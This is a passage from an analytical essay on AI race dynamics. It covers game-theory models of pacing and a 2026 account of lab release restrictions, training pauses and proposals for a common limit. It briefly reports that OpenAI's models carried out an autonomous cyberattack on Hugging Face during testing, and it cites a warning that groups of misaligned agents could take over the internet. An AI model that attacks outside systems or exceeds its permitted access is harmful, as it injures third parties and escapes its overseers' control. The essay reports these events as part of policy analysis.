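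The leader will wait for safety knowledge to catch up only if the technology isn't too far ahead of it. Otherwise, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing despite the danger.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Labs see each other's public models but not their internal ones, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race as soon as it finds out that the other has cheated. But a firm that cheats can race unseen for the length of the delay, and it keeps the lead it has built when its rival responds.

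With the numbers above and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the longest delay that still allows pacing is 0.61 units of time, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead of 0.30. With any longer delay, the profits from that lead outweigh the losses from the race that follows. The delay matters only at moderate levels of danger. When danger is low, firms race even if they can see everything, and when it is high, they can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

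This supports putting outside evaluators inside labs, since they could report a hidden speed-up before a new model comes out. Releasing models sooner would also help, but it would give rivals something to copy.

Both models assume that there are only two firms and that they agree on how dangerous the technology is. A lab that thinks the danger is low has no reason to respond to the restraint of a lab that thinks it is high. On the other hand, the firms in both models care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

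### How far rivals slow when one lab does

Gan calculates that if one of three labs, acting alone, cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 0.06%, the level under a common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

Most of that improvement comes from the restrained lab's own work. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance would have been about 61%, so their response accounts for only about four percentage points.

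When one lab is nearly out of the race, its rivals have two opposing incentives. They are in a tighter contest with each other, which gives them a reason to hurry. But each is also more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. The rivals would slow down if the commercial prize were large enough compared with everything else the labs have at stake, and speed up if it were smaller. In Gan's main example, the two incentives balance exactly for a small slowdown, so a lab that eased off slightly wouldn't change its rivals' behavior.

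### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. By then, it had started offering Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

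Anthropic held Claude back, but this didn't slow OpenAI, whose leaders reportedly had Anthropic in mind when they hurried to launch ChatGPT. They apparently knew about Claude but couldn't rely on Anthropic to keep waiting. In the models too, a rival has no reason to slow down if it doesn't trust the leader's restraint.

Anthropic may still have delayed the whole industry a little. If it had launched Claude in the spring or summer and Claude had become popular, Google would have learned some months earlier how many people wanted a chatbot. Any delay would have come from rivals not knowing about this demand, without any of them choosing to slow down. But hardly anyone might have noticed a chatbot from a small, little-known company.

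### The argument over Claude 3

Anthropic released its Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024 and reported that the largest, Opus, beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people who followed AI safety closely were angry, because they had understood from Anthropic's leaders that the company wouldn't push the frontier forward. Anthropic had never published a firm promise to stay behind. Its defenders thought a model slightly better than GPT-4, a year after GPT-4's release, hardly advanced the frontier.

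The dispute was partly about honesty and partly about whether the release would make OpenAI go faster. There was a reasonable argument that it would, because OpenAI had led for a year and a rival that catches up should make both firms work harder.

The evidence that Claude 3's release in March 2024 sped up OpenAI is weak. No document or insider account shows that it changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, 70 days after Claude 3, but most likely timed it to come before Google's conference. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had more than 18 months to work on successors before Claude 3 came out. It didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. OpenAI's lead was also already shrinking, since Google had released Gemini Ultra in February 2024.

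If releasing Claude 3 hardly sped OpenAI up, OpenAI would have moved at about the same pace had Anthropic withheld it. Critics who think the release did real damage have to believe that OpenAI responded in research that outsiders couldn't see.

### Restricted releases in the spring and summer of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. The restriction made the model harder to distill, but rivals still learned that such a model was possible. Anthropic could also keep using Mythos for its own research. Meta released its Muse Spark model the same month, so at least one rival didn't hold back.

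OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way in June, but not because Anthropic had done so. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the federal government had asked for it. He also said a limited preview was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

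*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 20 vetted partners took part in the preview. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but Fortune (2026) notes that he didn't specify them.

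Anthropic may have slowed OpenAI indirectly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos and one of OpenAI's hacking models had alarmed officials in Washington. A leader that shows how dangerous its model is can therefore prompt a government to delay a rival's release. But the alarm also affected Anthropic, which officials had forced that month to cut off foreign access to its two best models.

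In July, SpaceXAI, Meta and China's Moonshot all released strong models within about a week of GPT-5.6, whose release the government had delayed. They must have trained these models before the government's requests, so the restrictions may have helped them win customers but can't explain how they caught up. OpenAI remained free to work on GPT-5.6's successor.

### OpenAI's August slowdown

OpenAI's slowdown in August did affect research. After its models attacked Hugging Face during testing in July, the company stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, then restored these jobs one by one. In its August statement, OpenAI also said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

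OpenAI had its own reasons to pause some training: its models had caused an autonomous cyberattack, and it was worried about Astra's hacking ability. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

Anthropic seems to have taken some similar steps. 吕 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. The report may be unreliable, since it gives the wrong date for OpenAI's August statement. It presents these steps as a response to incidents involving Anthropic's own models, which the company had found by reviewing its past tests. If so, Anthropic was responding to the same kind of concern as OpenAI, and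 would have had reason to act even if OpenAI had not slowed down.

Anthropic kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI stayed close behind. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that on 8 September, five days after launching Astra, OpenAI revealed an even stronger internal model, which had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Rivals would have seen little sign that week that OpenAI had slowed down.

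### Calls to pace the frontier

That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all the labs should slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned AI agents might do if they were more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet.

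Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require a lab to slow down but would let others check whether it had. Amodei said some forms of coordination on speed would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

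Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the call, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Their support isn't good evidence that Anthropic's example slowed anyone. OpenAI had already slowed some training in August, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a warning against scaling at full speed, which Amodei's essay links to. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement in favour of pacing. Despite these calls, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 22 September.

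Curi and colleagues report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he was treating China as a rival that would never stop. If American labs believe this too, even those that would like to stop may keep going.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but no Chinese lab did. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' dangerous abilities and alignment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company can follow it completely without slowing down.

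### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, for 11 days, because of another security incident. The incident showed that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. Kahn reports that the pause covered training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's newest generation of models, while customers could use ChatGPT as usual. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the incident happened.

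OpenAI was again reacting to a problem of its own. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused. Anthropic must have finished Sonnet before the pause could affect its plans, but it evidently saw no need to postpone the launch. In September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results.

Anthropic later delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, so such a delay could hold back a whole generation of new models, although the lab can keep improving the ones it already has. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so customers wouldn't have noticed a slowdown.

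Anthropic's delay is the strongest candidate for a case of one lab's restraint leading to another's, because it came after OpenAI's pauses and went further. But Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants in law, such as speed limits on AI that improves itself. He had argued in September for slowing down, citing the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face incident. Alarm at the same developments, shared by both labs, explains the delay at least as well as OpenAI's pauses do.

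In the same November essay, Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If being ahead speeds up rivals, giving up part of a lead should slow them down a little. But he doesn't name a rival that slowed down after Anthropic did so. He also rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

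### Looking for a common limit

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only once they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

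Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last problem could be serious, because labs could obey a limit on predicting text and still make their models much better at carrying out tasks.

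Anthropic answered OpenAI's proposal by sharing information but did not promise to slow down. Sharing information is still useful, because labs can sustain pacing more easily when they can see each other's progress. But a lab could publish a figure for one model while secretly training a better one, so a common limit would also need inspectors.

### Did Chinese labs use the time?

A leader's slowdown could let Chinese labs catch up, but the slowdowns of 2026 were much shorter than the American lead. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, and Anthropic's delay lasted at least 42 days. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A pause of a few weeks would use up only part of that lead if the leading labs then returned to full speed.

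The scores so far don't suggest that the gap closed. Moonshot's best model was still 12 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score again in November. But it is too early to judge from scores, because if a pause delays pretraining, the effect may not appear until the next generation of models.

A follower might also slow down without choosing to. Chinese labs have learned from American models through distillation, so a leader that releases less gives them less to copy. This effect wouldn't require trust, an agreement or a government, so it is more dependable than relying on a hostile rival to follow the leader's example. But it would be limited, because distillation is only part of how these labs keep up.

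### Are the calls to slow down self-interested?

One reason critics doubt the labs' motives is that government limits might mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute this objection to the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, among others. A rule that makes every lab advance at the same speed would keep the labs in their current order. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

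A ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI proposed, would stop the leader first and let followers catch up. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model also begins with the leader stopping while followers catch up. A lab slightly behind could therefore have a selfish reason to support a ceiling, while the leader would gain more from a common speed limit.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, suspects that the labs don't mean what they say. According to Curi and colleagues, he pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving AI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly."

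Pacing would still be possible if the motive were selfish, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about their own profits and can still slow down together. But the motive does affect which promises rivals should believe. A rival deciding whether to slow down should give more weight to six weeks without pretraining than to support for someone else's essay, because a lab gives up a great deal by delaying and almost nothing by endorsing an essay. The delay should count for even more if outside evaluators can confirm it.
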